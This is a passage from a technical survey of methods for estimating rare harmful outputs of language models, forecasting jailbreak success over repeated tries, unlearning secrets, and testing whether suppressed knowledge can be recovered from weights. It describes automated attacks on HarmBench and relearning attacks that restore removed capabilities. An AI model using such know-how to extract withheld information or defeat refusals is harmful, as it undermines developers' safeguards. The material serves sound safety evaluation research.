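Each bound holds only for the temperature and the top-K value used, where top-K limits sampling to the K most likely tokens. For one request, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.8 increased the bound from about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ to 6 × 10⁻⁷. For another, the bound was about 70 times higher at a temperature of 0.4 than at 1. The search may have found a larger part of the harmful probability at 0.4, so the higher bound does not necessarily mean the model was more dangerous at that temperature. Lower bounds are therefore a poor way to rank models or settings.

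The proof also assumes that once a reply becomes harmful, it stays harmful however it continues. This is always true for the keyword-matching judge that Nazeri and colleagues used in three of their tests, although keywords can also appear in harmless replies. A language model acting as judge might change its verdict if a refusal followed. The total could then exceed the share of complete replies that the judge would call harmful.

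### Rare failures over random inputs

Developers also need to know how a model will respond to requests that nobody has tested. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simplified version of this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Their models use greedy decoding, so all the randomness comes from the input. They drew each input token independently, for instance from English words or fragments of Python code, and estimated how often the model would output a particular target token.

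Their transformers had only one, two or four layers, so they could run them on 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities. They chose targets with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, then gave each estimation method about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most targets even once.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, which here means searching for inputs that produce the target. Two others used what Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation. These fit a probability distribution to the model's activations (its internal values) on ordinary inputs, then calculate how often the activations would become extreme enough to produce the target. The better of the two splits the activations into two parts and treats them as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part turns 65,000 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

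They scored an estimate g of a true probability p by the loss

p/g − log(p/g) − 1

which is zero for a correct estimate, 1.4 for one ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. In the four-layer model, the better importance-sampling method had an average loss of 1.48, compared with 2.16 for the better extrapolation method and 2.62 for giving every target the same best-fitting estimate. A method would also score 1.48 if all its estimates were about 11 times too high, so even the best result was imprecise. These figures are also somewhat flattering, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other targets. In practice nobody would know those probabilities.

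Wu and Hilton nevertheless see promise in extrapolation because it doesn't need an example of the failure. In their extreme example, a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Importance sampling would fail because finding an input that produces a given hash is computationally infeasible. Treating the hash as random immediately gives a probability of one in 2²⁵⁶. A harmful behaviour with a well-hidden trigger might pose a similar problem. But extrapolation's weak point is that it assumes independence. When Wu and Hilton gave the better extrapolation method many more samples, its accuracy levelled off below that of importance sampling.

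The experiments cover single-token outputs and inputs made of unrelated tokens, which are very different from the long replies and ordinary requests that developers worry about.

### Forecasting the riskiest request

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that a full-size chat model's sampled reply shows the unwanted behaviour, for each request in a test set. From these measurements, they forecast the highest such probability among a much larger number of requests from the same source.

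Their method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Let Q(n) be the level of risk that one request in n exceeds. Under fairly general conditions, the extremes of a distribution approach one of three standard forms. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel form, for the quantity −log(−log p), which leads to

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−c)

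They estimate the constants C and c from the ten riskiest requests in the test set. Suppose the riskiest request in a hundred has a probability of one in a million, and the riskiest in a thousand has a probability of one in 10,000. In base 10, −log Q has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The formula predicts that it will fall by another third each time the number of requests grows tenfold, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The riskiest request in 10,000 should have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%.

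In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. They used up to 1,000 of the requests on each subject to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The share was 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000.

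The average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, however, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to the same transformed values for all the test requests.

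Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the harmful information. A model can compute that probability in a single pass, but the same information could appear in many other sentences. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku with 10,000 requests, drawing at least 100 replies to each and searching them for keywords. The forecasts had an average absolute error of 0.17, and 75% of the time they correctly predicted when the highest probability would exceed one half.

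Another forecast is the chance of at least one harmful reply when users send each of n requests once. This chance can be high even if no single request is especially risky. If each of 500,000 requests has a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one exceeds 99%.

The forecasts assume that future requests come from the same source as the test set and that the ten riskiest test requests show the shape of the tail. The assumption about the tail fails if the danger comes from a rare kind of request that differs from the others. If one request in 10,000 is of this kind, a test set of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, while 90,000 requests in deployment will almost certainly include some. The assumption about the source would fail if users changed their requests in response to refusals, and Jones and colleagues did not test such shifts. Their largest deployments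 were also small enough to test directly, so the accuracy of forecasts for millions or billions of requests is unknown.

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to avoid relying on a fixed sentence. If a share s of requests exceeds some level of risk, the chance that at least one of n new requests does so is

1 − (1 − s)^n

They estimated s from a random 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases, and the formula closely matched the results for the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test because both groups included paraphrases of the same requests. Unlike the extreme-value forecast, the formula can't predict a risk higher than any in the test set, since the estimate of s is then zero.

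### A power law for repeated attempts

Some users will send the same request many times. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast how many requests will produce at least one harmful reply in N tries. They assume that every try at a given request has the same probability p of success, independently of the others, and that p varies between requests according to a Beta distribution:

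f(p) = p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1) / B(a, b)

B(a, b) is the constant that makes the total probability one. Smaller values of a place more requests close to zero.

A request with success probability p survives N tries without a harmful reply with probability (1 − p)^N. Averaging this over all requests gives the expected share that never fail:

∫ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp = B(a, b + N) / B(a, b)

The integral is easy because the extra factor only changes the exponent of (1 − p) from b − 1 to b + N − 1. The constant B(a, b) equals Γ(a)Γ(b)/Γ(a + b), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. The share is therefore

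[Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × [Γ(b + N) / Γ(a + b + N)]

Only the second bracket depends on N. When N is large, adding 1 to the argument of Γ multiplies its value by about N, and adding a multiplies it by about N^a. So

share that never fail ≈ C × N^(−a), with C = Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)

Requests that produce no harmful output in N tries mostly have p below about 1/N, and under a Beta distribution the share of requests with p that low shrinks in proportion to N^(−a). Each tenfold increase in tries therefore divides the share of requests with no harmful output by 10^a, which is about 3.2 if a is 0.5 and about 1.4 if a is 0.15.

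With a yes-or-no judge, leak@k averaged over questions is one minus this share, so the model predicts

leak@k ≈ 1 − C × k^(−a)

On a plot with logarithmic axes, 1 − leak@k should approach a straight line with slope −a. Two points on the curve determine a and b. In the TOFU tests by Reisizadeh and colleagues, the model trained with NPO scored 0.206 at k = 1 and 0.745 at k = 128. If we treat those scores as shares of questions leaked, a = 0.26 and b = 1 reproduce both, and the forecast for k = 1,000 is about 0.85. The unbiased estimator of leak@k requires at least k replies per question, so it can't give a figure for k = 1,000 from 200 replies.

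Feng and colleagues fit a and b to the number of successes in n tries per request. They then scale the share of requests that survived those tries:

share surviving N tries ≈ share surviving n tries × (n/N)^a

If 20% of requests survive 100 tries and a is 0.37, about 8.5% should survive 1,000.

They tested this on 159 HarmBench requests with three automated attack methods, two target models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges, 12 combinations in all. From 100 tries per request, they forecast the percentage of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Using each request's observed success rate as p in 1 − (1 − p)^N, with N = 1,000, gave an average error of 12.04 points, largely because the formula gives a zero chance of success to any request that failed all 100 tries.

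The ranking of attacks also changed with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack succeeded less often than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A safety test that allows one try per request could therefore fail to identify the more serious threat.

Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, one by about six points. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency, and underestimates are more dangerous here than overestimates. Measuring error in percentage points also makes some forecasts look better than they are. One forecast of 96.4% was only 2.3 points below the true figure of 98.7%, but it put the share of surviving requests at 3.6%, nearly three times the true 1.3%.

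The power law describes repeated tries at each request. If users instead send N different requests once each, the chance of no harmful reply shrinks exponentially with N, because each request is a fresh draw from the whole distribution. For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, the fitted distribution (a = 0.37, b = 2.14) gives a 50% chance of no harmful reply in ten tries at one randomly chosen request, but a 20% chance in one try at each of ten such requests. An evaluator who confuses the two situations could seriously misjudge the risk.

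The Beta distribution is a convenient assumption. Nine of the 12 combinations passed statistical tests of fit. According to Feng and colleagues, the others had borderline results or too many requests that almost never or almost always succeeded. With only 159 requests, a pass is weak evidence that the shape is right, particularly near zero, where the shape matters most for large N. Their simulations suggest testing more requests with fewer tries each. With 10,000 tries in total, a = 0.4 and b = 4, the estimate of a was most precise at about ten tries per request.

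The model also implies that every request will eventually succeed. Some may never do so, for example because a filter always blocks them or because top-p excludes every harmful reply. If a share z of requests can't fail, the surviving share becomes

z + (1 − z) × C × N^(−a)

and levels off at z instead of shrinking to zero. A hundred tries per request can't reliably show which formula applies, since a request that never fails and one that fails once in 10,000 tries will both usually produce a hundred refusals.

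## Training against the whole output distribution

NPO and gradient difference train against one stored answer per question, so the model may still state the same fact in other words. The four methods below train on the model's distribution of replies instead. One penalises variety in those replies, and the other three generate replies during training and adjust their probabilities.

### Entropy optimization

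Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For the next token it is

H = −Σ P(token i) log P(token i)

which is zero when one token has all the probability. Scholten and colleagues, in the paper that introduced the sampling bounds, add entropy to an existing unlearning loss:

L = L_unlearn + λ_f × (average entropy on the forget set) + λ_r × (average entropy on the retain set)

The averages run over the tokens of the stored answers. λ_f is positive, so training narrows the output distribution on forget questions. λ_r is slightly negative, to keep replies to other questions varied. L_unlearn is the negative preference optimization (NPO) loss.

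The entropy term can't prevent leaks on its own, because a model that always reveals the secret also has zero entropy. Suppose the model answers the question about Nakamura's father with "mechanic" with probability 0.70, "teacher" with 0.15, "doctor" with 0.10 and "I don't know" with 0.05. With λ_f = 1, the entropy term at first pushes the logit of "mechanic" up by 0.39, while NPO pushes it down by only 0.30. In longer answers NPO usually has the larger effect, because its pushes add up over the tokens while the entropy term is an average. But once "teacher" becomes the most likely answer, the entropy term raises its probability further, which reinforces the squeezing effect. If the second most likely answer were a paraphrase of the secret instead, the entropy term would make that leak more likely.

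A second component, adaptive temperature scaling, works at decoding time. It averages the probability of the most likely token over the reply and switches to greedy decoding if the average exceeds 0.9. Scholten and colleagues chose this threshold because their models' average confidence had stayed well below it during training. Entropy optimization raises confidence much more on forget questions than on others, so the switch should mostly affect forget questions. Like top-p, adaptive temperature scaling only suppresses outputs, and anyone who runs the model with their own decoding code can leave it out.

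In Scholten and colleagues' TOFU tests with Phi-1.5, the average ROUGE-L overlap with the forgotten answers was 0.20, compared with 0.21 for plain NPO. The benefit was less variation in the leakage scores, whose standard deviation approached zero as λ_f increased. They conclude that this eliminates the risk of leaks under sampling, but it only makes the samples resemble the greedy reply, so anything that reply leaks will appear in nearly every sample.

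With a negative λ_r, replies to unrelated questions were more varied than after plain NPO, whereas lowering the temperature would make every reply less varied. The loss of utility was small and irregular. Raising λ_f from 0 to 1 reduced TOFU's utility score from 0.503 to 0.492 when the model had to forget 10% of the authors, and from 0.503 to 0.469 when it had to forget 5%.

### Partial model collapse

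When a model trains repeatedly on its own output, rare outputs tend to disappear. Suppose someone estimates a coin's chance of heads from three tosses, builds a new coin with that chance, and repeats the process. If heads came up once, the next coin has a one-third chance of heads on each toss and a 30% chance of showing none in its three tosses. After that, heads can never return. Researchers call this loss model collapse and usually treat it as a danger of training on machine-written text.

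In their later paper, Scholten and colleagues use it to unlearn. They first prove a result for simple categories. If every round of training mixes the model's own samples with a fixed set of examples from the categories worth keeping, those categories survive and all others eventually vanish. A language model needs something more, because nobody can list the replies it should give after forgetting. Partial model collapse therefore uses a reward to choose among the model's own replies:

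1. Sample n replies to a forget question from the current model.
2. Score each reply with a reward r, which is one minus its ROUGE-L overlap with the original model's greedy answer.
3. Select one reply, with probability proportional to exp(r/τ), where τ controls how strictly the choice follows the reward. In the experiments they simply take the highest-scoring reply.
4. Train the model to make the selected reply more likely, alongside ordinary training on the retain set, and repeat.

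In symbols, the next distribution p_{t+1} is the one that maximises

λ × average over the retain set of log p(y|x) + average over forget questions of log p(ŷ|x)

where ŷ is the reply selected from n samples of p_t. The method needs the forget questions but not their true answers, which helps when a developer no longer has the data or may not use it.

The four-answer example shows how fast this can work. Suppose "mechanic" has a reward of 0, every other answer has a reward of 1, and the model draws five replies per round. "Mechanic" wins only if all five replies are "mechanic", so its probability falls from p to p⁵ in one round. The other answers have equal rewards, so the first of them drawn wins.

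| Answer | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.0001 |
| Teacher | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Doctor | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| I don't know | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The other answers keep their relative probabilities, so this ideal version has no squeezing effect. It has no preference for honesty either, and the model now states a falsehood 83% of the time. The general rule multiplies each reply's probability by

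average of n·exp(r(y)) / [exp(r(y)) + Σ exp(r(yᵢ))]

where the sum covers the other n − 1 samples and τ is 1. This selection is gentler. With two samples per round, it reduces "mechanic" only from 0.70 to 0.60 in the first round.

Scholten and colleagues prove that if this process continues, the average of exp(r) on every forget question converges to its maximum and its variance goes to zero. The theorem rests on several assumptions:

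- The reward has an upper limit, and the original model gives some probability to replies that reach it.
- No question belongs to both the forget set and the retain set.
- Training has unlimited samples, and the model can represent any distribution exactly.

The last assumption is the furthest from practice. If a model gave the secret 99.9% of the time, five samples would contain a different reply only 0.5% of the time, and almost every update would train the model on the secret. In one set of runs, Phi-1.5 settled on replies with less than the maximum reward when it had fewer than ten samples per question. With ten, it reached the maximum, but only in the eighth epoch. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached the maximum within two epochs.

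A bad reply can earn the maximum reward. "Takashi Nakamura's father was a teacher" reveals nothing about the real answer, "Takashi Nakamura's father was a mechanic", but it shares five of its six words with that answer and earns a reward of only about 0.17. A blank reply shares no words and earns the full 1. Llama therefore learned to answer forget questions, and rewordings of them, by ending the reply immediately. This fully satisfies the theorem, but it would make a poor product, and users could tell from a blank reply that the developer had removed something.

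The main experiments tested Phi-1.5, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 12B on 10% of TOFU. Scholten and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings for each method and repeated the runs for the two smaller models with five random seeds. Partial model collapse had the best trade-off between forgetting and utility on all three models. It also leaked much less than the alternatives in the most revealing of 100 sampled replies. A model trained to say "I don't know" also did well on that test, but it leaked heavily when the researchers supplied a different opening for its reply, while partial model collapse resisted leakage in both tests.

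The forgetting score somewhat favours the method, because training optimises almost exactly what the score measures. The score is based on ROUGE-L overlap with the true answers, while the reward penalises the original models' greedy answers, which already overlapped with the true ones by 0.92 to 0.99.

Accuracy on general benchmarks fell modestly in most cases. On MMLU, it fell from 60.4% to 59.2% for Llama and from 71.5% to 69.3% for Gemma. The largest drop was on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, where Phi-1.5 fell from 76.2% to 68.9%. The baselines are the models before they were trained on TOFU, so learning its invented authors may account for part of the losses. Utility also dropped sharply when the distribution collapsed and then recovered, so it matters when training stops.

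### RULE

Reisizadeh and colleagues blame the leaks they found on forget sets that stay fixed throughout training. Their method, RULE (Robust Unlearning under LEak@k), keeps extending the forget set with the model's own mistakes. It starts from a model that has already gone through ordinary unlearning and then repeats three steps:

1. Sample replies to every forget question and every retain question from the current model.
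2. Judge each reply. Replies that reveal a forgotten answer join the forget set, and correct replies to retain questions join the retain set.
3. Continue unlearning on the enlarged sets.

The objective has the same form as before, a forget loss plus λ times a retain loss, and only the data change. Any of the usual losses can be used, and Reisizadeh and colleagues tested RULE with gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO and RMU. On TOFU they sampled 20 replies per forget question and 5 per retain question, trained for five epochs, and ran the cycle three times. The whole procedure took about two hours, compared with ten minutes for the initial unlearning. Generating replies took most of the extra time.

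RULE and partial model collapse both learn from the model's own samples, but partial model collapse makes one chosen reply more likely, while RULE makes every detected leak less likely. RULE therefore addresses the paraphrase problem directly. If NPO shifts probability from "mechanic" to "he repaired cars", the next batch of samples will probably contain the new wording, and training will then make that less likely too. However, RULE needs the true answers so that the judge can compare the replies with them, and it doesn't specify what the model should say instead of the leaked answer.

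RULE can only correct leaks that appear in its samples. A leak with a probability of 1% has an 82% chance of not appearing in 20 replies, and a 55% chance of not appearing in any of the 60 replies over three cycles if its probability stays the same. A user who asked 128 times would have a 72% chance of seeing it. Training against other leaks may also make this one rarer, but that isn't guaranteed.

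### Comparing the three on TOFU

Reisizadeh and colleagues ran their TOFU test on all three methods, using Llama 3.2 1B and the entailment judge. The last column of the table shows the average entailment score for replies to retain questions.

| Model | leak@1 | leak@16 | leak@128 | Retain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 | 0.369 |
| Retrained reference | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 | 0.382 |
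| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 | 0.369 |
| NPO with entropy optimization | 0.246 | 0.589 | 0.764 | 0.377 |
| Partial model collapse | 0.010 | 0.070 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
| RULE with gradient difference | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.397 |

Entropy optimization made leakage slightly worse here, unlike in the results Scholten and colleagues reported for Phi-1.5. The leak@k curve suggests the results differ because the entropy term did little to narrow the output distribution in this run. Samples from a narrow distribution are nearly all alike, so leak@k should barely rise with k. The plain NPO model's greedy replies leaked 19% of the answers, so a perfectly narrowed version would score about 0.19 at every k. With the entropy term, the score rose from 0.246 to 0.764 as k increased.

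The re-run used a different model from the original tests, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁵, and a β of 0.5 for NPO instead of 0.05. Its loss has no entropy term for the retain set, and its description doesn't mention adaptive temperature. The original tests also used top-p at 0.9, which removes many rare replies. In the re-run, even greedy replies leaked more often after entropy optimization (25.2%) than after plain NPO, so weak training is a likely explanation. The result is therefore poor evidence against entropy optimization in its original set-up, though it suggests that the method is sensitive to tuning.

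Reisizadeh and colleagues also argue that good unlearning should stop the model from sampling sensitive tokens without making its replies less varied. This objection in principle is stronger than their experiment, because narrowing a distribution without checking what the remaining replies mean can preserve a leak as easily as remove it.

Partial model collapse and RULE both greatly reduce leakage, but their retain scores differ. Partial model collapse lost over a third of the original model's score, a much larger drop than in its own paper. That paper used bigger models and measured utility mostly by the overlap of greedy replies, whereas the score here depends on samples at full temperature. The length of training could matter too, since utility dips when the distribution collapses. Reisizadeh and colleagues point out that partial model collapse adds nothing to the retain set.

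RULE has the opposite anomaly, a retain score higher than that of the retrained reference. The reference never saw the forget set, so its score should be a ceiling for a method that only removes things. RULE's additional training on retain questions probably explains the higher score. It collects the model's replies to these questions and trains on those that the entailment model labels correct. The retain score is the average of the same entailment model's labels for replies to retain questions.

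The same overlap affects the leakage scores. The entailment judge selects the replies RULE trains against and later counts the leaks. If the judge misses a wording that reveals the secret, RULE never adds it to the forget set and the test never counts it, so training could shift probability towards such wordings without affecting the score. Partial model collapse doesn't have this advantage in this table, because it trained on word overlap. A different judge would be a fairer test of RULE, and Reisizadeh and colleagues already use GPT-4o-mini to check leakage from other methods.

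TOFU also uses the same 400 questions for unlearning and testing. For the BBC news articles, RULE used training questions written by GPT-4o from the text, and the researchers checked that none matched the test questions. The gains were much smaller than on TOFU. Starting from a BLUR-NPO model, RULE reduced leak@128 from 0.79 to 0.68, but leak@1 rose from 0.12 to 0.15 and the retain score fell from 0.24 to 0.20. The settings differ in other ways, including the forget loss and the judge, but the contrast suggests that part of RULE's success on TOFU is specific to the training questions.

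RULE's leakage on TOFU was still growing when the test ended, rising from 0.029 at k = 64 to 0.041 at k = 128. Reisizadeh and colleagues fit a power law to each method's curve, like the one Feng and colleagues use for repeated attempts. RULE's fitted curve gives only 0.030 at k = 128, so extrapolating it to thousands of replies would probably underestimate the leakage. The paper also reports 25 repeated evaluations of a model labelled as RULE with gradient difference, but their average leak@128 is 0.830, almost exactly the score of plain gradient difference. The label is presumably a mistake, in which case the repetitions do not measure how stable RULE's own score is.

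Partial model collapse and RULE score far below the retrained reference on leak@k. The retrained model often guesses right within 128 tries, so a model that almost never does has either stopped giving normal answers or learned to avoid the correct one. Both produce a low leak@k score, but they have different consequences for privacy. Suppose a retrained model would name each of ten genres 10% of the time. The chance that any particular genre is missing from 128 replies is about one in 700,000. If an unlearned model names only nine of the ten, anyone who samples it enough can work out which genre the developer removed. Blank or garbled replies don't reveal the answer this way.

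For a developer who has promised a model equivalent to one retrained without the data, 0.041 is a worse result than 0.6 would be. A stopping rule based on the retrained model would suit that goal better. For example, the developer could train against a leak only while it occurs more often than a model without the data would guess it. This would require an estimate of that guess rate.

### Why reinforcement learning stops correcting rare failures

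Refusal training has a sampling problem much like RULE's. Reinforcement learning usually adjusts the model with a gradient of the form

average over sampled replies of [r(x, y) − b] × ∇ log π(y|x)

where b is a baseline, such as the average reward of the other samples for the same prompt. A reply with a reward below b becomes less likely, but only if the model happens to produce it. As Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, explain, a bad reply that never turns up can become less likely only indirectly, when other replies gain probability or when the model generalises from similar ones. The better the model gets, the fewer bad replies it samples and the less it learns about them.

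A case with two replies, one harmful and one harmless, shows how severe the slowdown is. If training follows the exact average gradient on the two logits, without a KL penalty, a small probability p of the harmful reply shrinks at a rate proportional to p². One factor of p appears because the model samples the harmful reply with probability p, and the other because a given change in a logit has less effect on a small probability. 1/p therefore grows at a steady rate, so going from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 takes ten times as many steps as going from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000.

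Real training uses batches, which makes progress more erratic. In batches of 250 replies, a failure with a probability of one in a million appears about once in 4,000 batches. A developer could transform the reward to penalize bad replies more heavily, but the penalty would have no effect until the model produced one. Zhao and colleagues also note that such changes usually reduce average performance.

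### RePULSe

The remedy that Zhao and colleagues propose is to look for bad replies deliberately. Their method, RePULSe (Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Low-reward Sequences), defines a target distribution that favours them:

σ(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) × exp(−κ r(x, y))

The formula resembles the optimum of refusal training with the sign of the reward reversed (κ is β in the paper). Suppose a harmful reply has a probability of one in a million and a reward 10 points below that of harmless replies. It makes up about 2% of σ when κ = 1 and 99.8% when κ = 2. The factor π(y|x) keeps the search on failures the current model might produce. As training removes some of them, σ shifts to those that remain.

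Sampling from σ directly is generally infeasible, so a second language model, the proposal q, learns to approximate it. For each prompt, q generates K replies, and each gets an importance weight to correct for the difference between q and σ:

wᵢ = vᵢ / Σⱼ vⱼ, where vᵢ = π(yᵢ|x) exp(−κ r(x, yᵢ)) / q(yᵢ|x)

Zhao and colleagues train the proposal q by minimising KL(σ‖q). This direction heavily penalises q for missing any kind of reply common in σ, whereas the opposite direction would allow q to cover only one kind of failure. A simpler training rule created a feedback loop in which q became more likely to repeat its samples for a prompt if they were all identical, so they chose a version that makes no update in that case.

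The main model then changes its weights in the direction

average over π of [r(x, y) − b] × ∇ log π(y|x) − α × average over σ of ∇ log π(y|x)

The left-hand term is ordinary reinforcement learning. The right-hand term is gradient ascent on the loss, as in unlearning, but on fresh bad replies instead of a stored forget set. In the two-reply case, while the harmful reply dominates σ, this term reduces that reply's log-odds by about the same amount at every step. Its probability therefore shrinks exponentially, without the slowdown, until the reply is too rare to dominate σ.

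The gradient-ascent term can also lower the probability of harmless replies. This happens when the samples from q include no bad replies, because the importance weights still sum to one. Zhao and colleagues usually got the best results with α between 0.1 and 0.2. Larger values hurt average performance too much, and smaller ones did little to reduce bad replies.

#### The toy experiment

To measure very small probabilities exactly, Zhao and colleagues trained DistilGPT2, a small early model, on the single prompt "This man is a" and limited replies to two tokens. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward. They counted a reply as bad if it contained any token from a short list, mostly swear words, and calculated the total probability of these replies without sampling.

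Two standard reinforcement learning methods reduced this probability quickly at first, then made little further progress. With RePULSe, it kept falling and ended much lower. The average reward was nearly identical for all methods, so a developer who watched only the average reward would have seen almost no difference between them.

#### The larger experiment

The more realistic tests used two chat models. SmolLM has 135 million parameters and its replies could be up to 20 tokens long, while Llama 3.2 has one billion parameters and its replies could be up to 100 tokens long. The training set had 20,000 prompts, some ordinary and some designed to elicit harmful replies. A reward model scored the replies, and those that scored below a low threshold counted as bad. The researchers read examples to set the thresholds so that most replies below them were egregious.

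RePULSe generates two sets of replies at each step, one from the main model and one from the proposal. For a fair comparison, every method received the same total number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the main model as the other methods. It still offered a better trade-off between average performance and the share of bad replies on new prompts. For SmolLM, the improvement appeared only among models that rarely gave bad replies.

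One of the comparisons used the same loss as RePULSe but sampled from the main model instead of a learned proposal. On average, that is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning with an extra penalty on low rewards. RePULSe did better than this version, which suggests that its benefit comes from finding bad replies, since penalising them more heavily alone did not match its results.

Zhao and colleagues also ran an automated attack that added text to ten new prompts, optimised to draw out a harmful answer. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of 1,000 replies fell below the threshold. RePULSe appeared to reduce the success rate, but ten prompts are too few to say by how much.

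The larger experiment doesn't test the very rare failures that motivated the method, because each training run was scored on 50,000 replies for SmolLM and 10,000 for Llama, far too few to measure a probability of one in a million. The evidence on such failures comes from the toy model, whose replies are two tokens long. As with RULE, training and testing also rely on the same judge. The reward model guides both the main model and the proposal, and its scores then determine which replies count as bad, so neither training nor testing catches harmful text that it scores too high.

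RePULSe also compares less well with standard methods when ordinary training can still improve the model. With a weaker KL penalty, models took longer to converge, and RePULSe fell well behind standard methods that had made twice as many updates. Zhao and colleagues expect it to catch up with enough computation, as it did in the toy experiment, but they did not test this at the larger scale. RePULSe may also struggle with models that start out with very few bad replies, such as frontier chat models, because the proposal begins as a copy of the model and may find too few failures to learn from.

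A successful proposal would be dangerous, since it is a language model trained to produce the worst replies the main model might give. Zhao and colleagues consider the risk small for the models they used, but a developer who applied the method to a highly capable model would have to guard the proposal's weights at least as carefully as the main model's.

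## Testing whether suppressed capabilities can be recovered

The low leakage scores of RULE and partial model collapse measure only the models' replies. The weights can still hold knowledge that no longer affects those replies.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that a model's weights can retain an ability that its replies barely show. They trained a small language model on English and Korean text and chose Korean as the ability to remove. They trained a second model, which they call the oracle, on the English text only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's next-token probabilities in both languages until the KL divergence between the two was close to zero, so a test that sampled replies could hardly have told the models apart.

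Both models then received the same training on Korean text, and the bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the oracle. A model that had started from random weights and copied the oracle learned about as slowly as the oracle, so the copying did not cause the difference. The bilingual model's weights must still have held some of the Korean it had learned earlier. The result was similar when the models had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

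A toy calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the logit of a secret answer equals g × s, where s is the strength of the stored fact and g is a gate that many facts share. With g = 1 and s = 8, the logit is 8. Unlearning can reduce it to 0 by setting s to 0, which removes the fact, or by setting g to 0, which leaves the fact in place. Either change divides the answer's odds by e^8, or about 3,000, so the output distributions are identical. If training on some other fact later moves g back to 1, the logit returns to 8 if the fact was left in place but stays at 0 if it was removed. Real networks don't have such simple gates, but many of the experiments below test for the same difference.

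### Three ways to look for hidden knowledge

| Test | What the evaluator does | Expected result if the knowledge is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Relearning | Retrains the model a little, then questions it | It improves no faster than a model that never had the knowledge |
| Harmless change | Stores the weights less precisely, or trains the model on unrelated text | The forgotten answers do not return |
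| Reading activations | Looks for traces of the knowledge inside the network's layers | The traces are no stronger than in a model that never had the knowledge |

Reverse and indirect questions can also expose a suppressed fact, but they don't alter the model and still depend on its replies. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, separates tests that alter the model from tests that alter the question or read the activations. It scores tests that alter the model or the question by the gain on held-out questions about the forgotten material, and uses other metrics for tests that read activations. It normally builds and scores a test on different data.

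### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Early relearning tests retrained a model on the forgotten facts and measured how quickly it recovered them. Fast recovery suggests that the facts were still stored in the model. But retraining also teaches the facts, and without a comparison nobody knows how many steps a model that had lost them would need.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids this problem. They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949 instead, and the training data had reflected that, would the weights after unlearning be predictably different? If so, they still carry the answer. With Y for the answer, θ for the trained weights and U for the unlearning method, removal requires

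I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it with an experiment:

1. Collect facts that are independent of one another, so that knowing some of them does not help anyone guess the rest.
2. Apply unlearning to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four fifths of the facts.
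4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

Learning when one event happened doesn't reveal when an unrelated event did, so if retraining on the first four fifths also brings back the answers for the last fifth, those answers must have come from the weights. In the toy calculation, retraining reopens the shared gate.

They used 628 multiple-choice questions for retraining and 157 for testing. Three of their datasets covered facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and questions from WMDP with overlapping ones removed. For the fourth dataset they invented people with random birth years and taught them to the model by fine-tuning. They tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, with each method tuned so that accuracy on other questions fell by no more than 5%. The main measure was

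recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For the pretrained facts, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%. Weaker unlearning settings don't explain this, because retraining still recovered most of the forgotten years when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on other questions fell to 25%.

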